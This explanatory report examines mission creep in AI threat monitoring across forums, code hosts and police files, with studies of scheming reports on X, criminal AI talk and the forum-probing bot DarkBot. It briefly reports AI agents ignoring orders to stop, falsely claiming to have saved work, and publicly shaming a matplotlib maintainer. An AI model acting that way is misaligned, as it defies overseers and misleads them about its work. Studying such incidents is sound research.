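# Mission creep in AI threat monitoring of forums, code hosts and messaging channels

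## What AI threat monitoring is and how it can outgrow its purpose

AI threat monitoring is the systematic watching of online spaces for misuse of AI systems or dangerous behaviour by the systems. AI companies, security firms, researchers and police all do it. They read forums where criminals trade tools, code hosts where programmers publish software, and channels on messaging services such as Telegram. Much of what they find is useful. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, broke up operations ranging from fake dating apps to surveillance systems for tracking dissidents, according to its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

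People who study the weaknesses of AI models can be hard to tell from criminals because they use the same words, publish code that criminals want, and often post in the same places. Mission creep happens when a monitoring system grows beyond its stated purpose in whom it watches, what it looks for, who receives the results or how long it keeps them. A system that a company set up to catch people who steal AI access could end up holding files on researchers, critics and open-source programmers, some of whom might then stop posting.

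### Who watches, and for what

The AI companies' teams call their work threat intelligence, which means collecting information on attackers, their tools and their methods to detect or stop them. They mostly study activity on their own products, but they also look outside. *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's public account of its team, lists the sources of its leads as the company's own detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners and "the open source". Google monitors the marketplace where criminals sell AI tools. Microsoft followed the channels of a group it was suing over abuse of generative AI, and its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes members guessing who the unnamed defendants were.

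Security vendors watch many of the same places. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reported the vendor Bitsight's finding that criminals sell an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, the passwords a program uses to access a paid AI service. Some vendors can see far more than a forum reader can. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Cisco's Talos group had collected from attackers' own machines.

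Academics and nonprofits make up a smaller group, and some of them watch for AI systems that misbehave. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) proposes using open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is intelligence drawn from publicly available material, to detect AI systems that escape human control. Its main precedent is the Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which gathers conversation logs that users have posted and searches them for signs of AI deception. Code hosts also offer clues. One AI agent was active on a code repository platform for 56 hours without a break, which no human could manage. Most of the material used in this monitoring comes from people, even though its targets are AI systems.

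Police and intelligence agencies can also draw on publicly available data and other agencies' records, as Kornweitz points out in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*.

All these watchers look for roughly four things: criminal use of AI, stolen access, dangerous tools, and AI systems that act against their instructions. In practice, the lists tend to be longer. Anthropic's 2026 report covers seven areas, from cyber operations and biological misuse to "illicit distillation", training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission. Stopping distillation protects the company's business at least as much as the public, and a mandate that mixes these two purposes has unclear limits from the start.

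### One post, from collection to consequence

Suppose that a doctoral student posts under a pseudonym on a public forum where about three hundred people discuss how AI coding assistants fail. She has found that text hidden in a web page can make an assistant ignore its user and print the API keys it holds, and she links to a working demonstration on a code host. The demonstration is dual-use code, meaning that defenders can use it to test their systems and attackers can use it to steal keys. The student and her post are invented, but each step that follows has a counterpart in what monitors have published about their work.

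First, software copies the post. Anthropic advertised for a "Threat Collections Engineer" to scrape external sources and build feeds from news sites and partners, from which Claude would extract attackers' methods and write search queries. Whoever chooses the sources also determines who can come under suspicion. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), an academic study of AI in the criminal underground, drew on forums that included some on video-game cheating and on earning passive income, so a cybercrime collection can easily include people who have committed no cybercrime. Someone must also decide whether an invitation-only channel counts as open. Bollinger and colleagues limit OSINT to methods that need no covert access, but signing up under an invented name comes close to covert access.

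The next step is a filter. The Vibercrime study used a keyword list that included "Claude", "GPT", "prompt" and "model", and the student's post would match several of these. Bollinger and colleagues expect AI to do this first pass, because people cannot read at the necessary scale, and they want human analysts to validate what it flags. Whoever writes the word list and sets the threshold has a good deal of power because of the base rate, the share of watched items that really are what the monitor is looking for. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) explains that when terrorists are very rare among airline passengers, even a screening system with a very low error rate flags far more innocent travellers than terrorists.

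For example, suppose a monitor collects 100,000 forum posts a month, of which 100 come from people doing real harm. Its filter catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The analysts receive 90 real cases and 999 false ones, so about one flag in twelve is right. The monitor then adds 900,000 posts from general programming forums with no criminals at all. The false flags rise to 9,999, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. The filter hasn't changed, but its flags are much less reliable because the monitor is watching more people.

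Then an analyst reads the post and has to decide whether the student is what she appears to be. Google has observed attackers posing as students in a hacking competition, or as security researchers, to get its Gemini model to help them. An analyst who knows this has reason to doubt the student's explanation, even though it is true. Her pseudonym may also count against her. One investigator told Bollinger and colleagues that finding no trace of a person online was now "suspicious in itself". Bollinger and colleagues add that investigators cannot use this sign to tell AI agents from people who guard their privacy, and they would use it only for screening. The *Singapore Consensus* on AI safety research, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), gives a related warning that AI providers' monitoring of their users can get in the way of useful red-teaming, which means attacking a system to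 find its faults before others do.

Even when an analyst correctly marks a post as harmless research, the record still exists. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, with exceptions for archiving, research and statistics (*The European Union general data protection regulation*, 2025). But a threat team has to judge what its purpose requires, and it can always argue that a harmless author may matter later.

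Anthropic then shares findings with governments, partners and the public "when relevant", or "where appropriate" in the wording of its 2026 report. Both phrases let the company decide. A partner that receives the student's post as a lead may never receive the note that cleared her.

What happens to the student depends on the least careful reader in that chain. An AI company may ban her account, a code host may take down her demonstration after a complaint, or somebody may report her to the police, as companies sometimes do. She may never learn that a forum post was the cause. These outcomes get very different amounts of scrutiny. Microsoft needed a court order to seize a website from the group it was suing, whereas a company can ban an account without outside approval.

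### Function creep and the four directions of growth

Scholars of surveillance usually call this kind of growth "function creep". The term had been widely used for years before Koops (2021) set out to define it in *The concept of function creep*. He describes it as a change in a data-processing system's "proper activity", meaning what the system is supposed to do, that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The system becomes a different kind of thing, even if each step looked like a little more of the same. Innovation can also transform a system, but the longer abstract carried by The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep* says that with creep, people do not sufficiently acknowledge the change as transformative, and so do not have the discussion it calls for. Mission creep is a slightly wider term, since it also covers growth that everybody noticed.

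Monitoring can outgrow its purpose in four ways. The first is by taking on new targets. The British internet provider BT installed a system called Cleanfeed to block child pornography, and because the system was already there, BT could later use it to block Newzbin2, a quite different site, according to Techdirt's *Classic Function Creep As EU Police May Gain Access*. Similarly, a monitor that tracks sellers of stolen keys takes on a new target if it starts to follow the student's forum because one seller once posted there.

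The second way monitoring can grow is by taking on new purposes. In 2011 the Dutch tax authority telephoned drivers of company cars who had declared that they would drive fewer than 500 private kilometres in the year. It had matched its list of these drivers with data from number-plate cameras, which had recorded their cars in places that suggested private use, such as an IKEA car park on a Sunday. Pekárek, Roosendaal and Sluijs (2013), in *Surveillance as a Service?*, stress that nobody had evidence of an offence (a driver could go to IKEA and stay under the limit) and that the authority presented the calls as a service. At an AI company, the tempting second purpose would be protective intelligence, which is monitoring meant to protect staff and buildings from physical threats. An archive of forum posts about the company's models would also include posts by its angriest critics.

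Sometimes no one decides on the new purpose. *Emergent AI Surveillance* (2025) describes general object-search systems that can re-identify individual people, although nobody trained them on data about humans.

Third, the data can go to new recipients. The European Union collected the fingerprints of asylum seekers in a database called Eurodac, and Techdirt reported on a plan to give the police access to it. Harm can start before any data is shared. When the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a data firm known for its ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government. Palantir had no access to the personal data, but Kornweitz uses the case to show that the possibility of such access put the workers in danger.

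The fourth direction of growth is longer retention. Police cameras around the English town of Royston photographed every passing car, and the police kept the number plates for two years, while a comparable Canadian system kept its data for 72 hours. Royston is not strictly a case of creep, because the two years were not an extension, but it shows why retention belongs on the list. Pekárek and colleagues point out that a long record with no specific goal can serve aims nobody had in mind when the cameras took the pictures, so long retention makes growth in the other directions easier.

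Kornweitz thinks Koops's account is too comforting. Koops recommends regular checks on what a system is doing and an open argument whenever it changes, which makes sense if creep is a deviation that people would correct once they saw it. Kornweitz sees creep as how algorithmic systems normally work, because their builders design them for reuse and powerful institutions decide which uses count as proper. If Koops is right, transparency may be mostly enough to prevent creep, but if Kornweitz is right, everyone may see the expansion and it will still go ahead unless somebody has the power to refuse it. The examples above seem to support each of them in part, since drivers learned of the Dutch matching only when they got a phone call, while the plan for Eurodac was public.

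### Why "public" does not settle the question

The student published her post, so it seems she cannot object if someone reads it. Criminals can read the forum, and it would be odd to bar only the people who are trying to stop them. But this argument covers only reading, and monitors do more than that.

Monitoring systems aggregate what they collect. Any passer-by could see a car in Royston, but only the police had a record of its movements over two years. Similarly, one forum post reveals little, but five years of posts, combined with the times at which the student uploads code, may reveal her employer, working hours and opinions.

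Analysts also identify the people they monitor. If a student's pseudonym keeps her forum posts separate from her career, an analyst who links the two produces information that was not public before. The pseudonym is useful to her even if someone could trace it.

The expectations of a small community matter too. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of "contextual integrity" is that a flow of information is fair when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. The three hundred regulars know that the student reports flaws to the companies concerned, and that "I robbed it again" is a joke. Someone reading the same words in a police file could take them for a confession. Expectations are weaker on a large platform with millions of strangers, so the case against monitoring is weaker there too. Monitoring public spaces may still be acceptable, but a monitor has to justify archiving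 posts, linking them to a name and passing them to a new audience separately from reading them.

### When a safeguard counts as having held

Almost every monitor has rules. Their wording says little about whether they work, so the useful evidence is what happened when somebody with power wanted an expansion and a safeguard stood in the way. There are four possible verdicts:

- **Held**: the safeguard refused, exposed or reversed the expansion.
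- **Held in part**: it narrowed the expansion, or it stopped or exposed it only after people had come to harm.
- **Failed**: the expansion went ahead although the safeguard was in force.
- **Untested**: there is no record of anyone with power pushing against it.

A safeguard can earn the first verdict only if it has faced real pressure to expand the monitoring. Exposure counts if the safeguard itself revealed the expansion, as when an audit finds it. If the expansion comes out through a leak to a journalist, the audit that missed it gets no credit. "Untested" describes the evidence and is not a criticism, since a good rule may deter people from asking to expand the monitoring, which leaves no trace. But an untested safeguard may also have failed, because creep in Koops's sense goes unnoticed.

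Eight mechanisms come up again and again in proposals for keeping monitors within bounds.

| Mechanism | What it does | What real pressure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | Names what the monitor may look for and excludes the rest | An owner or sponsor wants a new group or topic covered |
| Independence of funding | Keeps the budget away from those with a stake in the findings | A funder dislikes a finding, or offers money for wider watching |
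| Outside audit | Lets people whom the monitor does not control inspect its files | Auditors ask for records that the monitor wants to withhold |
| Public logs | Put requests, bans and takedowns where anyone can read them | A government or company wants an action to stay quiet |
| Binding appeal | Lets the affected person go to someone who can overturn the decision | The appeal body rules against the monitor's leadership |
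| Purpose limitation | Bars the use of data for a purpose other than the original one | Another department or agency asks for the archive |
| Retention limits | Force deletion after a set time | Investigators want old records for a new case |
| Expiry dates | End a power unless someone renews it | The date arrives and the holder wants to keep the power |

Several of these safeguards have known weak points. Purpose limitation is binding law in the EU, but Kornweitz notes that broad national-security mandates can override it, and that it is often unclear which new purposes are incompatible with the old one. Requiring legal process before anyone traces a person works only while the list of accepted legal instruments stays short, as *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues about a proposed identity system for AI agents in China. Public logs can help people evade detection. Bollinger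 and colleagues published their detection methods only as a general framework because detailed signatures would help people avoid detection, and other monitors will give the same reason when outsiders ask what they are looking for.

Funding is perhaps the least obvious reason a monitor might outgrow its purpose, since even one independent of AI companies may need to expand to survive. Bollinger and colleagues regard sustained funding from outside the AI industry as the most valuable single reform, because a monitor funded by the companies may go easy on them. But they also expect political interest to fade, and they advise the new body to keep proving its worth through "findings that serve purposes beyond LoC preparedness" (LoC is loss of control). Their list of what a full monitoring regime would track already includes unusual financial activity and possible access to AI by extremists.

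## What monitoring studies collect and what they find

AI companies and security vendors publish reports on the criminals they catch, but *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* points out that they generally keep the underlying data private. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many harmless posts a threat team read for each finding. A few researchers, mostly at universities or nonprofits, publish their counts. They work much as a threat team does, with a keyword search, an automated filter and a closer reading of what remains, so their figures are a fair guide to how much a monitor collects and how often it is wrong.

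### Reports of misbehaving AI on X and Reddit

The Loss of Control Observatory began as a prototype at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and is the main precedent for the independent international monitor that Bollinger and colleagues propose. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its search for evidence of scheming, which the paper defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system. Laboratory tests had already produced such behaviour, but critics objected that the tests were contrived, so the researchers looked for cases that ordinary users had run into and posted on X (formerly Twitter).

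The researchers searched for posts that named an AI product, contained either a word associated with scheming or an expression of shock, and included a screenshot or a link to a chatbot conversation. The search collected 3,391,950 posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful cases, removed the clearly irrelevant posts and left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, then read each remaining post with its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, where 5 meant that a scheming-related reading was more plausible than a mundane one. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

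Most of these incidents were mild, with 516 scoring exactly 5, 30 scoring 7 or more, and none scoring 9. In the only incident to score 8, an AI agent published a blog post shaming the maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, after he rejected its code. More typically, agents ignored orders to stop or falsely claimed to have saved work. The researchers found nothing catastrophic, and they accept that the most damaging incidents, such as deleted databases, may have come from incompetence rather than scheming.

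The monthly count of incidents rose from 65 to 319 over five months, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7. This suggests that the increase wasn't only due to people complaining about AI more often. But several popular AI agents came out during that period, and the researchers can't tell whether AI behaved worse, people used it more, or users became more willing to post good evidence.

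The Observatory logged 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 in total, according to 新浪网's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. The July figure is close to the 319 incidents the original study found in the month to 12 March, so the increase looks like less of a leap than press coverage such as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) suggested. Either the count fell by half in the spring and then recovered, or the Observatory has changed how it counts, in which case the two sets of figures aren't comparable. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reported the Observatory's caution that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to talk about failures.

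The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, paid for the prototype and funds the Observatory. The Observatory is therefore financially independent of the AI companies, but it depends on a government that might later want it to monitor other things.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues also suggest looking next at Reddit and developer platforms such as GitHub, though they have not announced a plan to do so. They justify collecting posts from X on the ground that people shared them publicly to raise concern about an AI system. Programmers mostly write on GitHub to get their work done, and they don't file a bug report or discuss a failed update for that purpose. The Observatory would therefore need a new justification for collecting there.

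*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Google and the University of Edinburgh, used a much broader definition of what counts. It covered 5.7 million posts made between January 2025 and June 2026 in 1,000 of Reddit's topic forums. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite model kept about 575,000 that described harm from AI or real distress about it. The model then summarised each of these and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories that it had derived from the posts.

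Most complaints were about everyday problems. About 45% of the posts expressed frustration with a product, 16% concerned false or inaccurate output, and 14% described psychological distress (a post could fall into several categories). About 8,500 posts mourned an AI companion that a company had withdrawn or altered. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew its GPT-4o model, and in February 2026, when it retired the model for good. Posts about AI agents acting beyond their instructions rose steeply in early 2026, at about the same time as the Observatory's count. The two studies used different platforms and different models, so their agreement is some evidence of a real increase, although both depend on what people chose to post after the same product launches.

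Rowe and colleagues recommend that companies' product safety teams run the method continuously on forums about their own products, and say it would work equally well on support tickets and app reviews. This could get faults fixed sooner, and it would also give a company a standing, searchable collection of complaints about itself.

### Talk about AI on criminal forums

The Vibercrime study, by researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, used CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has scraped from underground forums. The archive covers general hacking forums and specialist ones on hijacked accounts, search-engine fraud and romance scams. The search collected every thread with at least one matching word and every thread on a board with a matching title, 808,526 in all. Of these, 97,895 dated from between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared,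 and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and one of the two read more than 20,000 further discussions. They later repeated the exercise on a smaller scale with threads up to 10 July 2026.

The researchers found a lot of talk about AI but rather little crime that depended on it. Forum members were excited about "dark AI", meaning chatbots advertised as free of safety rules, but hardly anyone described getting useful results from them. The makers of one much-publicised product conceded that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability. Skilled members saved time on ordinary programming, often for their day jobs or hobbies, while beginners still did better with ready-made scripts that have circulated for years.

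Criminals adopted AI for junk websites that earn advertising money, social media bots and romance fraud, all of which already relied on automation. One seller offered fake nude images of any woman for a dollar each. From January 2026, forum members took up Claude for coding on a large scale, much as the software industry did, though mostly for generic tasks. The researchers found that the safety rules in commercial models made large-scale abuse harder, because workarounds often stopped working within days. Their main advice to industry, policymakers and police was "don't panic".

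Anthropic's reports of serious operations don't contradict this, because a company sees what its customers do with a model, while these researchers saw what people chose to discuss on forums anyone could join. The study is good evidence that AI had not transformed low-level cybercrime by mid-2026. It is weak evidence about organised groups or state hackers, who have little reason to post on such forums.

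Other researchers think that reading forums is no longer enough, because members, knowing that outsiders collect their posts, have moved the valuable conversations elsewhere. In *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026) describe DarkBot, a system they built that joins the conversation and asks questions. It consists of eleven language-model agents with separate jobs. Some decide whether a thread is worth entering and whether a reply is an attempt to trick the bot. Others choose a line of questioning from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. The last agents rewrite the question in the forum's slang and check it against a list of forbidden topics.

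The researchers first ran a simulation on 100 CrimeBB threads. DarkBot saw only the opening post, and a language model simulating the forum could answer its questions only with what members had written. The opening posts contained 32.3% of the attack techniques mentioned in the full threads, and DarkBot's questions raised the share to 72.8%. A single agent with the same instructions reached about 51%.

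They then tested DarkBot on live forums. They published the same twenty opening posts on BlackHatWorld, an ordinary website, and Dread, a dark web forum, and let DarkBot take part in one copy of each. Over seven days, human replies in a thread with the bot contained on average 3.85 more pieces of useful intelligence than those in its matched copy (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 7.38). The bot probably helped, but the true gain could be close to zero.

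DarkBot entered 104 existing conversations on four forums and posted 213 messages. No forum banned it, and no member openly accused it of being a machine. One user described the structure of a stolen database and confirmed that the thief still had access to it. In the earlier matched test, another user had explained how he used Gemini to defeat audio CAPTCHAs and create GitHub accounts in bulk, and the researchers reported his method to Google and GitHub. Defenders would want these disclosures, and passive reading would have missed them. But the users made them because DarkBot asked, and in that respect it produced some of the evidence it collected.

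### How often a flag is right

All four projects depend on filters, so a low base rate hurts them as it hurts any threat team. Write *p* for the base rate, *s* for the share of relevant posts that the filter catches, and *f* for the share of irrelevant posts that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of flags that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 1,000 of one million posts (0.1%) are relevant, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 950 relevant posts and 9,990 irrelevant ones. About 9% of its flags will be correct.

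A second filter can remove many of the false flags, but how many depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it is as good as the first and its mistakes are independent, it keeps 903 of the relevant posts and only 100 of the others, and 90% of the flags are right. But two language models that read the same post will tend to misjudge the same things, such as a joke without context or a demonstration that looks like an attack. If the second filter repeats 30% of the first one's false flags, 2,997 irrelevant posts remain and only 23% of the flags are right.

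Human review helps more but takes many hours. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones. At two minutes a post, they would need about 365 hours to read everything the first filter flagged, or 130 hours to read only what passes the imperfect second filter.

| Stage | Relevant posts kept | Irrelevant posts kept | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
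| First filter alone | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Plus second filter with independent errors | 903 | 100 | 90% |
| Plus second filter that repeats 30% of the errors | 903 | 2,997 | 23% |
| First filter, then human review | 855 | 500 | 63% |
| Both filters (30% of errors repeated), then human review | 812 | 150 | 84% |

Even in the last row, a person has confirmed 150 harmless posts as threats, and 188 of the 1,000 real cases have been missed. For a monitor that handles a million posts a month, that is 1,800 wrongly confirmed posts a year.

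The published error checks are too small to show which row a real study resembles. For the Observatory's prototype, two experts scored 52 posts by hand. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. That is good agreement, but the researchers had chosen the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, so the test shows that the model ranks posts roughly as experts do, not how often it errs when most posts are irrelevant. If the model wrongly gave a high score to just one in every 500 of the 183,420 posts it read, about 365 of the 895 high-scoring posts would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts is unlikely to detect an error that rare.

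Rowe and colleagues checked 100 posts, half of which the filter had flagged. They report a precision of 0.70, meaning that 70% of the flagged posts were relevant, and a recall of 0.97, meaning that the filter caught 97% of the relevant posts. At that precision, about 170,000 of the 575,000 flagged posts aren't about AI harm as the researchers define it, though they expected later sorting to remove some of these. The reported recall is too high because half the checked posts were flagged, while in the full collection unflagged posts outnumbered flagged ones by about nine to one. The published figures correspond to one missed post among the 50 unflagged ones. At that rate, the filter missed about 100,000 relevant posts and its recall was nearer 80%. This estimate rests on a single missed post, so the true recall could be much higher or lower.

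The Vibercrime researchers ran a more revealing check by reading random samples of threads as well as those a language model had picked out as being about coding with AI. About two in ten of the model's picks were irrelevant, and its judgments about what a thread showed, for instance that AI had helped someone over a technical barrier, were almost always wrong. The picks were longer and more interesting than the random threads. On their own they would have given a thoroughly misleading picture in which AI coding dominated the forums, because the model had selected threads that matched its prompt. Monitoring teams that read only flagged threads will never discover this, so a regular random sample seems one of the easiest checks to run.

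Some groups are more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. The Observatory's scoring rules list jokes, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and hypothetical discussion as typical noise, and the researchers discard incidents from experiments. Satirists, security testers and AI safety researchers all produce this sort of noise. A threat filter would also pick up novelists, who need to know how a poisoning or a break-in works, and critics, who use the filter's search terms when they accuse AI companies of lying and sabotage.

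These people also post about the same subjects all year. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 1% of posts overall but 20% of those by security testers. A tester who posts once a week will collect about ten flags in a year. An analyst who opens the tester's file may treat the flags as ten separate pieces of evidence, even though they all come from the same filter error.

### The limits the researchers set themselves

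None of the four teams asked the people they studied for consent, and their reasons differ. The Vibercrime researchers couldn't have obtained it from every forum member, and they rely on British Society of Criminology guidelines that allow research without consent in publicly accessible communities, particularly research on collective patterns rather than individuals. Bossi and colleagues say that asking would have been impractical and would have spoiled their test of whether the bot could pass for a person. Rowe and colleagues say that posting in public is not consent to research, but they went ahead on the view, common among university review boards, that public and pseudonymous data without identifying details needs no human-subjects review. Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat the posts as consensually shared because the people who wrote them wanted others to see them.

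The teams also differ in how well they hide the identities of the people they study. The Vibercrime researchers did not try to identify anyone, did not name the forums, altered every quotation and kept the data on their own machines, because even a perceived link to crime could get a forum member into legal trouble. Other academics can get that data only under a licence. Rowe and colleagues released paraphrased summaries instead of the original posts, so nobody can find an author by searching for a phrase.

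Shaffer Shane and colleagues removed usernames before anyone reviewed the posts, but their paper includes the identification numbers and links of the posts it uses as examples, so a reader can reach each post's author in one click. Many of these people wanted attention for what had happened to them and may not mind. Some, though, were describing how an AI tool had destroyed their own or a client's data, and removing their usernames does little to protect them if the links stay.

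Bossi and colleagues faced the hardest case, because DarkBot deceived people. The data protection officer reviewed the work first, and a university ethics committee then questioned the team at a hearing before approving it. The team scrambled usernames, limited how long it kept raw data and put a general privacy notice on the university's website, where few members of Dread are likely to see it. DarkBot could enter only public threads, not forums that required payment, an invitation or proof of affiliation. It had to avoid discussing drugs, weapons, violence, pornography and health, and to end the conversation if anyone suspected it was a machine. Because others could use the method for fraud or surveillance, the researchers release the code only for scientific use, to applicants who explain their purpose and justify it ethically. However, they named the forums and published links to the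 threads.

The rule limiting DarkBot to public threads held only in part. Several forum members preferred to continue in private and messaged the bot's accounts. The bot didn't reply there, but the researchers read the messages after the deployment and treated them as part of the intelligence they had collected, including personal Telegram handles and a chat address. Their plans for future work include moving conversations to private channels and automating the search for hidden communities, areas that their own rules had put off limits. This is known only because the researchers disclosed it, to their credit, and a commercial threat team that did the same would not face a similar expectation to publish.

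### What posts cannot show

Public posts are poor evidence of intent, whether an AI system's or a person's. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the line between an AI system that is bad at following instructions and one that pursues its own goals as inherently blurred, and a screenshot rarely shows which one it is. Forum members exaggerate, repeat news stories and advertise things that don't work, and by 2026 many of those offering cheap access to Claude were cheating other members. The Vibercrime researchers warn against reading their results as evidence that anyone committed a crime.

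Posts also don't establish who wrote them. One person may run several accounts, and an account may have no person behind it. When Bossi and colleagues put forum messages through a commercial detector of AI-written text, DarkBot's messages on BlackHatWorld scored 7% on average and other users' messages 28%, meaning the bot's messages were rated more human. Anyone else who scraped BlackHatWorld or Dread in those weeks will have stored DarkBot's questions as posts by ordinary members, and a monitor looking for people unusually interested in attack methods would have had good reason to flag them. This problem will grow if more monitors use bots.

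None of the studies can turn its counts into a rate, because the Observatory would need to know how many times AI systems could have misbehaved and didn't. Only the AI companies hold anything like that information. The Observatory has asked the companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

Closed channels are the largest gap in what these studies collect. The Vibercrime researchers saw nothing of invitation-only groups, and they acknowledge that the communities they study may have moved to Discord and Telegram. They doubt that this hides a transformation, because a useful new criminal tool would normally lead to sales and tutorials on the open forums. Bossi and colleagues conclude from the same decline in public discussion that the valuable material has gone private and that monitors have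 to collect it there. Data from open forums alone can't show which reading is right, but only the second gives monitors a larger mandate.

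## Case reports: critics of AI in police and company threat files

Harmless people ended up in the forum researchers' data mostly because of filter errors. In 2025 and 2026, by contrast, critics of AI ended up in police and company files because an analyst read what they had said, or heard that they planned to protest, and decided that it mattered to security. Some of these critics had talked about violence, and others had complained at a town meeting. Press accounts often blur that difference, so the wording of the documents matters.

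### "Anti-tech extremism" in police files

In May 2026 WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers, which are offices where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*, analysts at the New York police's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau wrote that turmoil from AI could set off big protests within five years, and that these might "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". WIRED noted that the label "anti-tech violent extremism", which the unpublished reports use, appears in no public DHS or FBI report on domestic extremism. The label therefore has no published definition, so outsiders can't check whether analysts apply it to the right people.

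The New York forecast describes a progression from a new technology to lawful protest to violence. Police can't observe violence before it happens, but they can observe protest, so a forecast like this directs their attention to protesters.

Some of the files concern people any police force would want to know about. The New York bureau wrote about the arrest and trial of Ziz LaSota, who allegedly led a group with extreme views on AI. Reports have linked the group to several murders. Riethmüller's *Internal documents* describes a report by a private company that monitors social media for government agencies. The report covered a server on the chat platform Discord where people called for violence against technology executives and power plants. A person normally has to join a Discord server to read it, so somebody at the company probably had an account there, which stretches the idea of open-source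 intelligence.

Other files concern people who only spoke in public. Several fusion centers tracked town halls and budget committee meetings where residents came to complain about data centers planned for their neighbourhoods. Riethmüller adds meetings of municipal councils and school administrations, demonstrations against Tesla, and a nonprofit's video about the harm that data centers do. In these files, the New York and fusion center reports moved from tracking threats to tracking viewpoints. The analysts grouped people by what they were talking about and treated criticism of technology as sufficient reason to include them, although a complaint at a budget meeting shares only its subject with the LaSota case.

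Police can have an innocent reason to note a meeting. Officials removed or police arrested speakers at data center hearings in at least six states, according to a WIRED count repeated in the Miami Herald's *FBI flags 'anti-tech extremism' as AI opposition grows*, so a police force may want to know when to expect a crowd. But it can learn that from the date and likely attendance, without recording what the residents think.

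The passage that the Miami Herald, Gizmodo and Riethmüller all quote comes from the New York police, although the Herald's headline attributes the new category to the FBI. The FBI told Gizmodo only that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes. The files show that several levels of government were circulating reports on the subject, but they are weaker evidence that the FBI has adopted the category.

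News outlets also disagree about how the files became public. Tom's Hardware describes them as leaked, while the Miami Herald reports that WIRED obtained them through public records requests. If the Herald is right, public records law was a partial safeguard, because it exposed reports that the agencies' internal rules had allowed, though only after those reports had circulated. Nothing suggests that any agency withdrew one.

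### The Philadelphia bulletin

One bulletin shows in more detail how analysts moved from tracking threats to tracking opinions. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, produced the 13-page bulletin on 4 December 2025 and shared it with other police agencies across the country. About three pages concerned AI data centers. The Intercept published the bulletin six months later with an article by Sledge and Biddle (2026), *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*. Philadelphia Inquirer reporters wrote that they could not independently verify the bulletin, and a police spokesman declined to discuss it (*Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could*, 2026).

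The analysts judged that "domestic violent extremists" were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers through physical or cyber attacks. They had "medium confidence" in the threat to the region and admitted "a lack of specific information on plans to target" any data center near Philadelphia. They based the assessment on news articles, a journal article and open-source reports from DHS, so some of the posts may have reached Philadelphia after being selected by someone at another agency who was looking for threats.

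The posts varied a great deal. Gizmodo's *Philly Cops Are Reportedly Monitoring Anti-AI Memes, According to Internal Alert* describes the most serious, a thread on an anonymous image board in which a user asked how to disable an entire data center and others replied with several methods of attack and advice on not getting caught. Police would have been careless to ignore it. The bulletin also cited users who talked of burning data centers down or visiting them with explosives. These comments could be threats or bluster, and the posts alone are not enough to tell which.

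The analysts then cited a Facebook meme about bringing a "tannerite and gasoline" vibe to data centers (tannerite is an explosive used for target practice) and a reference to the revolt against thinking machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*. They also noted that people on a local anti-capitalist blog criticised data centers for their environmental and economic effects. Unlike the thread, this criticism contained no method or target.

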